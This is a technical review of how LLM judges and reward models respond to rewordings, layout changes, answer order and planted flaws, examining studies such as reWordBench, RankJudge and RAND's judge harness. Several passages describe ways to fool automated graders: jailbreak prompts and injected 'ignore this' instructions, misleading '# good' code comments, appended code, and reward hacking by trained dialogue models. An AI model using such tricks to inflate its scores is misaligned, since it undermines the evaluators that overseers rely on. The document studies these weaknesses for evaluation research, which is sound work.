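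How useful this is depends on what the score is for. A system that picks the best of several candidates benefits if the better reply scores even slightly higher. A tenth of a point would hardly matter in a report on average quality. A developer could also strip stray speaker tags with a line of code.

Ties may also help explain the slight loss of agreement. The usual version of Kendall's τ adjusts for tied pairs, so a judge that gives a hard pair equal scores can get a higher τ than one that guesses. Weighting breaks nearly every tie, even when the model has little basis for a preference. It also requires access to the probabilities, which Vasselli and Watanabe did not use in 2024 because they expected OpenAI to stop providing them.

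### Training on a judge's score

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a judge's scores to train dialogue models. The researchers checked Claude Opus 4.5 and two small open models against human ratings on 50 samples from DailyDialog. Claude was too expensive to run throughout training, so they used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose scores correlated with Claude's, and they found examples of reward hacking in the resulting dialogue models. The validation only measured correlations on existing samples. Such a check could easily include copied utterances and stock replies, since a program can produce thousands of them without a second model.

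### Whole conversations

All of these tests alter one reply at a time. A long conversation can have faults that no single reply reveals, as when an assistant contradicts what it said four turns earlier. Developers now often have LLM judges grade complete dialogues, but a coarse scale can hide one bad turn. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, grades each dialogue on five aspects, each with five levels from 0 to 1. Correctness carries 30% of the total and adaptability 10%, so a drop of one level lowers the total by 0.075 for correctness and 0.025 for adaptability. A fault too small to lower an aspect by a full level does not change the total. *ToolTurns* also warns against interpreting small differences in the second decimal place.

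In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test and ran it on 21 recent judges. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, from machine learning, biomedicine or finance. One conversation has a single flaw in a single turn. The seven kinds of flaw include contradicting an earlier answer, forgetting an instruction, inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain and refusing to answer a question that the document does answer. The judge gets credit only if it correctly picks the better conversation, locates the flawed turn and names the kind of flaw. In a five-turn conversation, random guessing would succeed once in 70 attempts.

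Tang and colleagues generated the two conversations separately instead of editing one to produce the other, because a judge could otherwise find the flaw by looking for the only difference. They also made sure that both conversations gave the assistant the same opportunity to make the mistake. If the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the good conversation also asks something the document can't answer, and the assistant admits it. This test is closer to real use than one based on a speaker tag, but the tester no longer knows exactly what differs, so a second model has to confirm that the planned flaw is present and that neither conversation has any other flaw.

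Tang and colleagues treat each attempt as a match between a judge and an item and compute Elo ratings, as in chess. The judges' ratings spanned nearly 1,200 points. On the usual Elo scale, this means the best judge's odds of success on an item are about 1,000 times the worst judge's. If the best judge solves an item 99% of the time, the worst would solve it about 9% of the time. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranked above leading proprietary ones. Weaker judges tended to assign most flaws to one category. Rewriting the prompt for a mid-ranked judge did not make it competitive with the best judges at its price.

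The strict scoring could understate a judge's usefulness to someone who only needs to identify the better conversation, though the ranking of the judges stayed stable under a looser criterion. Tang and colleagues' decision to remove the items that judges failed most often is more debatable. They removed them after a human audit and a separate training experiment both found wrong labels concentrated there. But this would also remove any correctly labelled flaw that all 21 judges overlook, the kind of flaw a developer would most want to know about.

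## Reward models: small rewordings that change the preferred answer

If a reward model's scores depend on phrasing as well as content, any chatbot trained on them will learn the phrasing that scores well. Most tests for this fault make the same change to two responses and check whether their ranking changes, because the Bradley-Terry objective depends only on the difference between their rewards.

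A rewording that lowers the rewards of two responses equally doesn't change which one is preferred. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions about tables. Renaming the columns lowered the reward by more than 0.05 in 14.2% of examples. But wrong results lost about as much as correct ones, and correct ones had been about 0.20 ahead on average, so ranking accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. If a response leads by only 0.02, even a slightly uneven drop could reverse the ranking.

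Raw scores still matter in training. Wu and colleagues found that some changes barely affected ranking accuracy but shifted the rewards drastically, which they warn may make reinforcement learning unstable.

### Twenty-eight changes to one benchmark

Their benchmark, reWordBench (March 2025), alters the items of an older one. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the best models ranked the chosen response higher at least 95% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspected that overfitting explained part of this success. They altered the items in 28 ways, which fall into three groups:

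- Nine controlled changes follow fixed templates. They include adding quotation marks, a made-up web address or the phrase "and true is true" several times over, and encoding the prompt in a simple cipher.
- Ten naturalistic changes imitate noise in real text. They include paraphrasing, translating into Spanish and back, converting to speech and back, typing errors and deleting a word.
- Nine changes target one domain. Four alter Python code, one alters the format of answers in mathematics, and four are jailbreak prompts for the safety items.

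One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", while the rejected one lists three animals. After paraphrasing, the prompt asks for two species that inhabit the sea, the chosen response is "Shark and dolphin", and the rejected one still lists three animals. The ranking of the two responses should therefore stay the same.

The team tested ten of the highest-ranked models on the RewardBench leaderboard of 2 December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which return a number for each response, and three were generative models, which compare both responses and pick the better one. The table gives the ranking accuracy, in per cent, of four of the ten models before and after some of the changes. The accuracy before a change varies because some changes can't be applied to every item.

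| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Chosen answer placed in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 79 → 64 | 95 → 81 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike characters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
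| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the faulty one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |
| The other program's code added at the end | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 80 → 49 | 99 → 49 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |

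These models lost between 8 and 16 points when the text was paraphrased. Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin one, caused a larger drop than typing errors, although a human reader could not see the difference. Software stores the two letters under different codes, so the model receives unfamiliar text.

Some accuracies are far below the 50% expected from random guessing. All the Python answers end in a return statement, so any code added after it never runs. When the team added the faulty program after the correct one and the correct program after the faulty one, the 8B Skywork model got only 15% of pairs right. In about 85% of pairs, it gave the higher score to the answer that runs the faulty code but ends with the correct code.

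A few of the changes are debatable as tests of invariance. When the prompt contains the chosen answer and an instruction to ignore it, a grader could reasonably mark down a response that repeats that text, which only the chosen response does. The cipher tests also measure whether a model can decode the prompt. One of them shifts each letter by two places, but the paper's example prompt describes a shift of 13. Paraphrases and typing errors are a better guide to ordinary use, although the team checked its automatic paraphrases by hand only on a small scale.

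Measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy also misses changes that happen to help. The accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B, another of the classifiers, rose from 70% to 91% on the Python pairs when both programs had "# bad" after every line. The paper's measure counts this as better than perfect robustness, but a flip rate would have shown that at least a fifth of the verdicts changed.

The best classifier on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, sometimes by a small margin. When the team added a made-up Twitter handle, the 8B Skywork model fell from 92% to 90%, below a 3B model that stayed at 91%. Even so, a developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench rank could easily have chosen one that was worse on slightly different text.

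### The answer format in mathematics

The format swap exposed a fault in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The correct response always puts its final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and the wrong response always puts it after the heading "# Answer". A program that looked only for the box would score 100% on these pairs. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or the answers, the 8B Skywork model's score fell from just over 95% to 73%.

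This artefact probably comes from how the benchmark's answer pairs were built. *RewardBench* compares reference answers with incorrect model-generated answers from the PRM800K dataset, so the correct and incorrect responses come from different sources and differ in style.

The model can't have relied on the box alone, because its accuracy would then have fallen to zero. Suppose the box adds a fixed bonus to the reward, which goes to the correct response in the original pairs and to the wrong one after the swap. If both responses had the same format, accuracy would then be between 73% and 95%, so the benchmark may have overstated this model's mathematical accuracy by up to 22 points. Eight of the ten models lost between 5 and 23 points. The 20B InternLM2 model lost nothing, so a reward model can score well on these pairs without using the format.

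*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork's developers had already removed from this version of the model's training data 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Even without shared prompts, a model could learn to favour boxed answers from any mathematics data in which the good solutions use them.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cites the artefact as one reason why RewardBench is no longer relevant for the best reward models. Another is that GPT-4 chose the better response in some of the harder chat pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The paper recommends RM-Bench, which takes its good chat answers from a single model, GPT-4o, and creates the bad ones by inserting errors, sometimes by changing one word. Because both responses start from the same model's text, they are less likely to differ in ways unrelated to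 quality. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2 makes guessing harder by setting three rejected responses against each chosen one, but it still takes its responses from several models.

### Penalising different scores for a paraphrase

Wu and colleagues also tried to train a more robust reward model. They started with HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations with scored responses, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each response. They then trained the reward model to minimise

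$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(RM(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\tilde y$ its paraphrase and $s$ the score in the dataset. The first term penalises inaccurate scores. The second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and $\alpha$, which the team set to 10, controls how much that difference counts.

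A model could satisfy the second term alone by giving every response the same score. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a model trained only for consistency answered "Yes" to every question about a medical image and its accuracy fell to chance.

A simpler remedy, data augmentation, adds the paraphrases to the training set as extra examples with the same score:

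$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(RM(x,y)-s\big)^2+\big(RM(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose the correct score is 3. The two methods penalise the same errors very differently:

| Score for the response | Score for its paraphrase | Loss with augmentation | Loss with the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.32 | 6.56 |

Augmentation gives the two cases the same loss, since each score is off by 0.4 in both. With the penalty, the inconsistent pair's loss is about 40 times that of the consistent pair.

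The team trained one model by each method and a standard model on the original data alone. These are their accuracies on the original and altered items, in per cent:

| Category | Standard | Augmentation | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
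| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty gave the highest accuracy on altered items in every category except Safety, and the lowest accuracy on the original items in all four. According to the paper's abstract, the penalty roughly halves the drop on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items, which fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on the altered ones rose by 3.6. On Safety the drop also shrank, from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but only because accuracy fell more on the original items (by 5.7 points) than on the altered ones (by 2.2). Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 lacks safety examples.

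They also argue that accuracy on the altered items measures quality better, because overfitting inflates accuracy on the original items. This is convincing for mathematics, where the artefact is known. In the other categories, the model lost three to six points on unaltered text, and a developer should treat that as a real decline in quality unless someone shows that those points also came from artefacts.

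In the Chat Hard category, the penalty helped less with paraphrases, which were used in training, than with other changes, which were not. The drop under paraphrasing went from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop under the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty may therefore work by making scores less sensitive to surface detail in general.

A more robust reward model should also lead to better text. To test this, the team had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. In a second test, they trained the language model on responses chosen this way. Outputs chosen with the paraphrase penalty won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs chosen with the standard reward model.

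The judge in these comparisons was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the training paraphrases. The penalty had taught the reward model to score Llama's phrasing as highly as the original, and the judge may have favoured phrasing like its own. A third model wrote the responses, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the team compared only outputs of nearly equal length, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%, from 100 to 250 samples each. Even with 250 samples, the margin of error on the 52% figure is about six points, so it could reflect no advantage. The team didn't include the augmented model, so these comparisons don't show whether the simpler method would have done as well.

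### CROME: training on the causes of quality

Training on paraphrases teaches a reward model which differences between answers to ignore, but not which ones should affect its score. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to teach both in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* with CROME, a method that adds two kinds of pairs to ordinary preference data.

For the first kind, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists what makes an answer to the question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. For the second kind, CROME attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Two explanations of a blood-pressure drug are equally useless as answers to "How do I bake bread?", whatever their length or layout, so the correct verdict is a tie. The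 loss for such a pair is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper prints an extra minus sign in front of this term, which must be a slip, since it would reward unequal scores.)

reWordBench was not publicly available, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt 23 of its changes with help from its creators. Using Gemma-2-9B as the base model, CROME was the most accurate under 21 of them. It lost 19.8% of its accuracy between RewardBench and the altered items, compared with 21.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also augments the training data. The two losses are close. CROME led RRM by 5.3 points on the original items, and the reported percentages imply a lead of about 5.7 points on the altered ones. Most of its advantage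 therefore comes from being a better reward model overall, though unlike the paraphrase penalty it did not give up accuracy on the original items to get there.

In six comparisons with RRM on RewardBench, CROME scored 6.5 to 12.4 points higher on Safety, but it scored lower on Chat Hard in three of the six. Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of tied pairs. Pairs with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best method was to rewrite the worse answer until its content matched the better one, and then label the two as tied. They argue that paraphrases can change the content by accident and cover only a narrow range of the variation in real responses.

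CROME also chose better responses from sets of candidates, this time as judged by GPT-4, which had no part in writing the training pairs. With 4 candidates, its choice beat the standard reward model's in 28% of cases and lost in 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. CROME won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties in both cases, so its lead grew because there were fewer ties.

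### Newer reward models

The models tested in reWordBench stayed competitive for some time. The 27B Skywork model was still fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Tests published in 2026 often use its successors, the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of 2025. These models are much less biased towards style, but rewording still affects their scores.

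The evidence on style comes from RM-Bench, which writes each answer in plainer and more elaborate styles. In its hard setting, the correct answer has the plainer style and the wrong one the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
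| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The older models scored below chance in the hard setting. The smallest V2 model beat the old 27B model there with about a fortieth of its parameters, so the improvement can't come from size and probably comes from the training data. *Patterning in Practice* also trained a 9B model on the older Skywork preference data, and that model scored 42.4% in the hard setting, almost the same as the old 27B model.

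In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 26 reward models under ten perturbations. They converted the gap between two responses' rewards into a probability that the chosen response is better, which they treated as the model's confidence, and measured how far it fell after each change. The effect size is the average fall divided by its standard deviation across pairs. On chat items, replacing key words with synonyms gave an effect of 0.45 for the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and 0.44 for its predecessor. Translating the responses gave 0.55 and 0.44. Making the responses longer or adding more formatting raised the newer model's confidence, which fits its better results on style.

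The published table shows that 22 of the 26 models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence under at least one change, although the paper's text says 21. A model can become less confident and still rank the answers in the same order, so Zang and colleagues tested whether their measure predicts anything in practice. They trained chatbots with ten of the reward models, once on clean data and once on perturbed data, and had GPT-5 compare the two versions. The version trained on perturbed data tended to do worse when the reward model's measured risk was higher (rank correlation −0.88). But they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out the middle tends to make a correlation look stronger.

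Rewording the prompt can also change how a model ranks the answers. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then phrased the request for one of those styles in three ways. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four answers in the same order for all three phrasings in only 58% of cases. This measure is strict, since even swapping the two worst answers counts as a failure. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank all four answers at once, kept the same order in 16% of cases, although it was about as accurate on pairs as the Skywork model (69.8% against 70.0%).

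Reward models were more stable in other tests. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), their preferences remained stable under paraphrasing. The chosen responses met a particular user's requirements and the rejected ones did not, so the content differed substantially and the better response probably scored well above the other. Zang and colleagues also found reward models much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

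A mathematical reward model can be stable under rephrasing and still respond weakly to invented content. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two models that score the separate steps of a solution. Rephrasing lowered their average scores by only 0.01 and 0.02, while changing numbers lowered them by 0.85 and 0.45. Invented content lowered the average by 0.78 in one model but only 0.15 in the other.

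A hint from the user can also change the ranking. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added a suggested answer to questions, in the form "I think the answer is …". When the suggestion was wrong, an 8B Skywork model built on Qwen switched to preferring it on 20% to 37% of the questions it had ranked correctly without the hint, depending on the question set.

The changes behind these figures were not tailored to any particular model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for rewordings that would reverse the preferences of particular models, including two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and found them. Correcting the models' internal activations restored only some of the original preferences.

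## LLM judges: changes of layout, wording and instructions

A tester can change three things in an LLM judge's prompt without changing the quality of the answer being judged. These are the answer's surface (spacing, wording or length), its presentation (especially whether it comes first or second), and the judge's instructions, including any extra information in the prompt.

Some verdicts also change on a plain repeat of the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract this noise. They send each original prompt twice and compute

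$$E = CR - RR$$

where $CR$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated and $RR$ is the share that stay the same after a perturbation. If 86 of 100 verdicts survive a change but only 91 survive a plain repeat, the excess $E$ is 5 points, not 14. In October 2026 they tested five judges released that year. On pairs of answers to ordinary user questions, the judges repeated between 90.7% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 98.2% (GPT-6.1 Sol) of their own verdicts.

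Noise also affects averages. For *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

### Spacing, paraphrase and length in RAND's tests

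RAND, a US research organisation, released *Judge Reliability Harness* in March 2026 and tried it on four benchmarks. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, and HarmBench covers harmful content; both require a yes-or-no verdict. Persuade consists of school essays graded from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm contains records of AI agents at work. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded.

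The RAND team chose ten items from each of the first three benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them and Gemini 3 Pro check the rewrites. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the target label, averaged over the four judges. The last column shows the judges' average error on the essays. The team numbers its layout tests, and the row names are based on the assumption that the numbers follow the order in which the team describes the tests.

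| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade | Persuade: average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text, repeated | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 | 0.83 |
| Blank lines added or removed | 72.5 | 61.7 | 35.0 | 1.30 |
| Extra spaces within lines | 82.5 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 0.50 |
| Indented lines | 80.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 0.68 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 0.95 |
| Longer version | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 | 0.85 |
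| Shorter version | 72.5 | – | 47.5 | 0.83 |
| Rewritten so that the verdict should flip | 50.0 | 63.3 | – | – |
| New essays written to deserve each grade | – | – | 68.0 | 0.34 |

The RAND team concludes that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do. But a judge can disagree with a target label either because it is unstable or because it is wrong. On Persuade, the judges matched the target for only 37.5% of unaltered essays, so the 35% agreement after a change in blank lines is almost no evidence that the change had an effect. Relative to the unchanged texts, the three layout changes lowered agreement by an average of 13 points on HarmBench and 5 on FORTRESS, and raised it by 5 on Persuade. The largest drop from a harmless change, 26 points, came from paraphrasing on FORTRESS.

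Paraphrased essays had the highest exact agreement of any altered essays, but their average error was larger than that of unchanged essays. The misses must therefore have been large, about 2.4 points each. One possible reason is that GPT-4o mini corrects a twelve-year-old's grammar when it paraphrases an essay. A judge of writing quality should then raise the grade, and the test would count that as a failure. Changing the blank lines produced the largest average error, 1.30 points, which is the study's best evidence that layout matters for essays.

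Ten items are too few for most of the comparisons the team makes. A score of 40%, or four of ten, has a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 69%. The team also compares how much each judge's scores vary across tests. On Persuade the standard deviation was 17 points for Claude and 11 for Gemini, and on HarmBench it was the reverse. A judge that was right half the time on every test would show a standard deviation of about 16 points across independent samples of ten, so chance could explain all of this variation.

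The team suggests that typos are more likely to disrupt judges than changes of meaning are, but its tests moved spaces and lines and never introduced a typo. A judge could easily tolerate one kind of change and not the other.

Another conclusion is that judges are steadier on yes-or-no verdicts than on a six-point scale, but this advantage disappears after correcting for guessing. Averaged over all tests, judges matched the target 70% of the time on FORTRESS and 65% on HarmBench, which use yes-or-no verdicts, and 48% on Persuade, which uses the six-point scale. A random guess succeeds half the time with two options and one time in six with six. If guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 100, the three results become 41, 30 and 37. The judges also did poorly on the one test of sensitivity on the yes-or-no benchmarks, in which rewrites were meant to reverse the verdict. On FORTRESS, they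 gave the new verdict only half the time, though some of the rewrites may have been too mild to justify a reversal.

The cheapest judge, Llama 4 Maverick, had the highest average on FORTRESS and HarmBench and was within a point of the best on Persuade. The samples are too small to show that it is the best judge, but these results give no reason to assume that an expensive model will be more stable.

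### The agent records

For AgentHarm, the software edits the record of an agent's work message by message. It edited sixteen records to break the grading criteria and sixteen to meet them. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 here because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned.

| Judge | Violations recognised | 95% interval | Good records accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
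| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 64–97% | 15 of 16 | 72–99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 64–97% | 15 of 16 | 72–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 64–97% | 12 of 16 | 51–90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 44–86% | 15 of 16 | 72–99% |

*Judge Reliability Harness* presents these as opposite weaknesses, with Opus missing subtle violations (scoring 68.75% against 87.5% for the others) and Gemini flagging good records. Each claim rests on a difference of three records. Even if Opus failed on every record that GPT-4o failed on, plus three more, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.25, and any other overlap would give a higher one. The same holds for Gemini's three extra false alarms. The contrast is worth testing again with more records, but it is too weak a basis for choosing which judge to buy.

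People also had to repair 14 of the 16 violating records but only 2 of the 16 good ones. The violating records needed repair mainly because GPT-4o's safety training limited what it would write. The violations are therefore largely human work, which probably makes them more realistic but also means that the software can't yet produce such tests unaided.

### Padding, tone and citations in 2026

Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of the LLM judges they tested from 2026 penalised answers padded with redundant sentences, despite instructions to ignore length. Early LLM judges had a reputation for favouring long answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did favour the padded ones. The test items came from CALM, a 2025 collection of bias tests by Ye and colleagues, who used GPT-4-Turbo to add the padding.

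Padding only the worse answer does not reveal a bias against padding, because a judge that punishes padding then chooses the better answer more firmly and looks robust. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer. They counted a judge as biased if the lower end of the confidence interval for its excess was above 5 points, and all five judges were biased by this criterion.

The judges also reacted to an emotional tone and to invented citations attached to the better answer. Tone and padding together lowered the 2026 judges' average accuracy on maths and science questions from 94–98% to 77–84%.

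Some of this is probably not error. On those questions both answers reach the correct result, and the better one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. A rewrite that begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" loses some of that advantage, as does one full of repetition. One of the invented citations attributes to Nelson Mandela a remark about a young bird leaving its nest, and a judge arguably should mark an answer down for it. Lukassen and colleagues express the same reservation about the citations, and say that only rewrites that hold clarity fixed could isolate the effect of tone.

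### Which answer comes first

Swapping the order of two answers is the cleanest of these perturbations because it leaves their wording unchanged. In the same tests, the swap changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for any 2026 judge, compared with 37 and 21 for the two 2024 judges. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from the newest LLM judges.

Presentation order still affects judgments when the answers are nearly alike. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each. The median plan has about 1,050 words, and the edit changes 2% of them. Judges saw each of 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to choose the sounder plan. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were right in 86% to 88% of single presentations, but in both orders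 for only 78% to 79% of pairs. (Fable declined some items, and Opus's answers are used for those.) Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single presentations and in both orders for 43% of pairs.

The share of pairs in which the order decided the verdict is twice the difference between these two figures, because a pair that the judge gets right in only one order adds half a point to the first figure and nothing to the second. That share is 46% for Opus 4.6 and between 14% and 20% for the two strongest judges.

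These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary pairs because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had already solved in both orders, and those are the pairs on which judges are consistent. They also called each judge only once per order, so some of the changes in verdict are noise. Human reviewers' verdicts suggest that about 14% of the items lack a clear flaw, which leaves a judge little basis for choosing. The two October studies are therefore compatible. A current judge mostly ignores order when one answer is visibly better, but becomes unreliable when the difference is small.

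When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order of the two plans, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the planted flaw in 92% of cases. In the other order, it apparently gave the flaw too little weight, sometimes because the tampered plan was more specific or closer to common practice. Scoring each plan alone removes the order effect, but it lowered the accuracy of every judge tested that way by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 fell to 68.8%, when random guessing would score 50%.

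Other recent tests also find that order has large effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no option to declare a tie. They chose the same position both times, and so changed their preferred summary, on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that where order changed the verdict, four judges' first verdicts agreed with the reference on 47% to 51% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 60% to 69% where order made no difference.

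No general rule predicts which position a judge prefers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, however, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 open questions.

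Measured position bias can come partly from how a program reads the verdict. To save money, some programs skip the judge's written explanation and take the verdict from the probabilities for its first token, the first piece of text it would produce. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges would not have begun with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a reading on those pairs returned whichever answer was shown first. This shifted measured position bias by up to 42 points but in most conditions changed accuracy by less than one point, so a developer who checks only accuracy wouldn't notice.

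Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places, up to 24 in 100 beyond chance. The models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges. The researchers couldn't determine whether the bias comes from the models' training, the lack of an explanation or the way the models report a verdict.

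### SAGE: measuring consistency without human labels

All the accuracy figures above need someone to decide which answer is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and may declare a tie. The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking of the six answers, which captures contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

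In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. These are the results for four of the thirteen judges and for people:

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
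| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

The abstract states that even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. This matches Gemini's result, but GPT-5-Chat's figure is 44%.

The second measure adds less than it seems to, because whenever the two orders disagree, at least one of the two verdicts has to change. The number of changes therefore can't be lower than 15 times the instability. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, that minimum is 3.75 and the actual number is 4.08. Across the thirteen judges, contradictions between different pairs required fewer than one further change per question. The judges rarely produced cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and most of their inconsistency was between the two orders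 of a single pair.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that instability reflects both order effects and ordinary randomness. They repeated the whole test ten times with two judges and found almost identical scores. This shows that the average is reproducible, as expected with 9,750 pairs, but individual verdicts could still change from run to run. Subtracting the rate at which verdicts change when the same pair is judged again in the same order would show how much of the instability comes from order effects.

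The human figures are not directly comparable either. The team gave the two orders of a pair to different annotators so that people couldn't remember their verdicts. The 33% therefore includes disagreement between people, while Gemini's 25% is how often one judge disagreed with itself.

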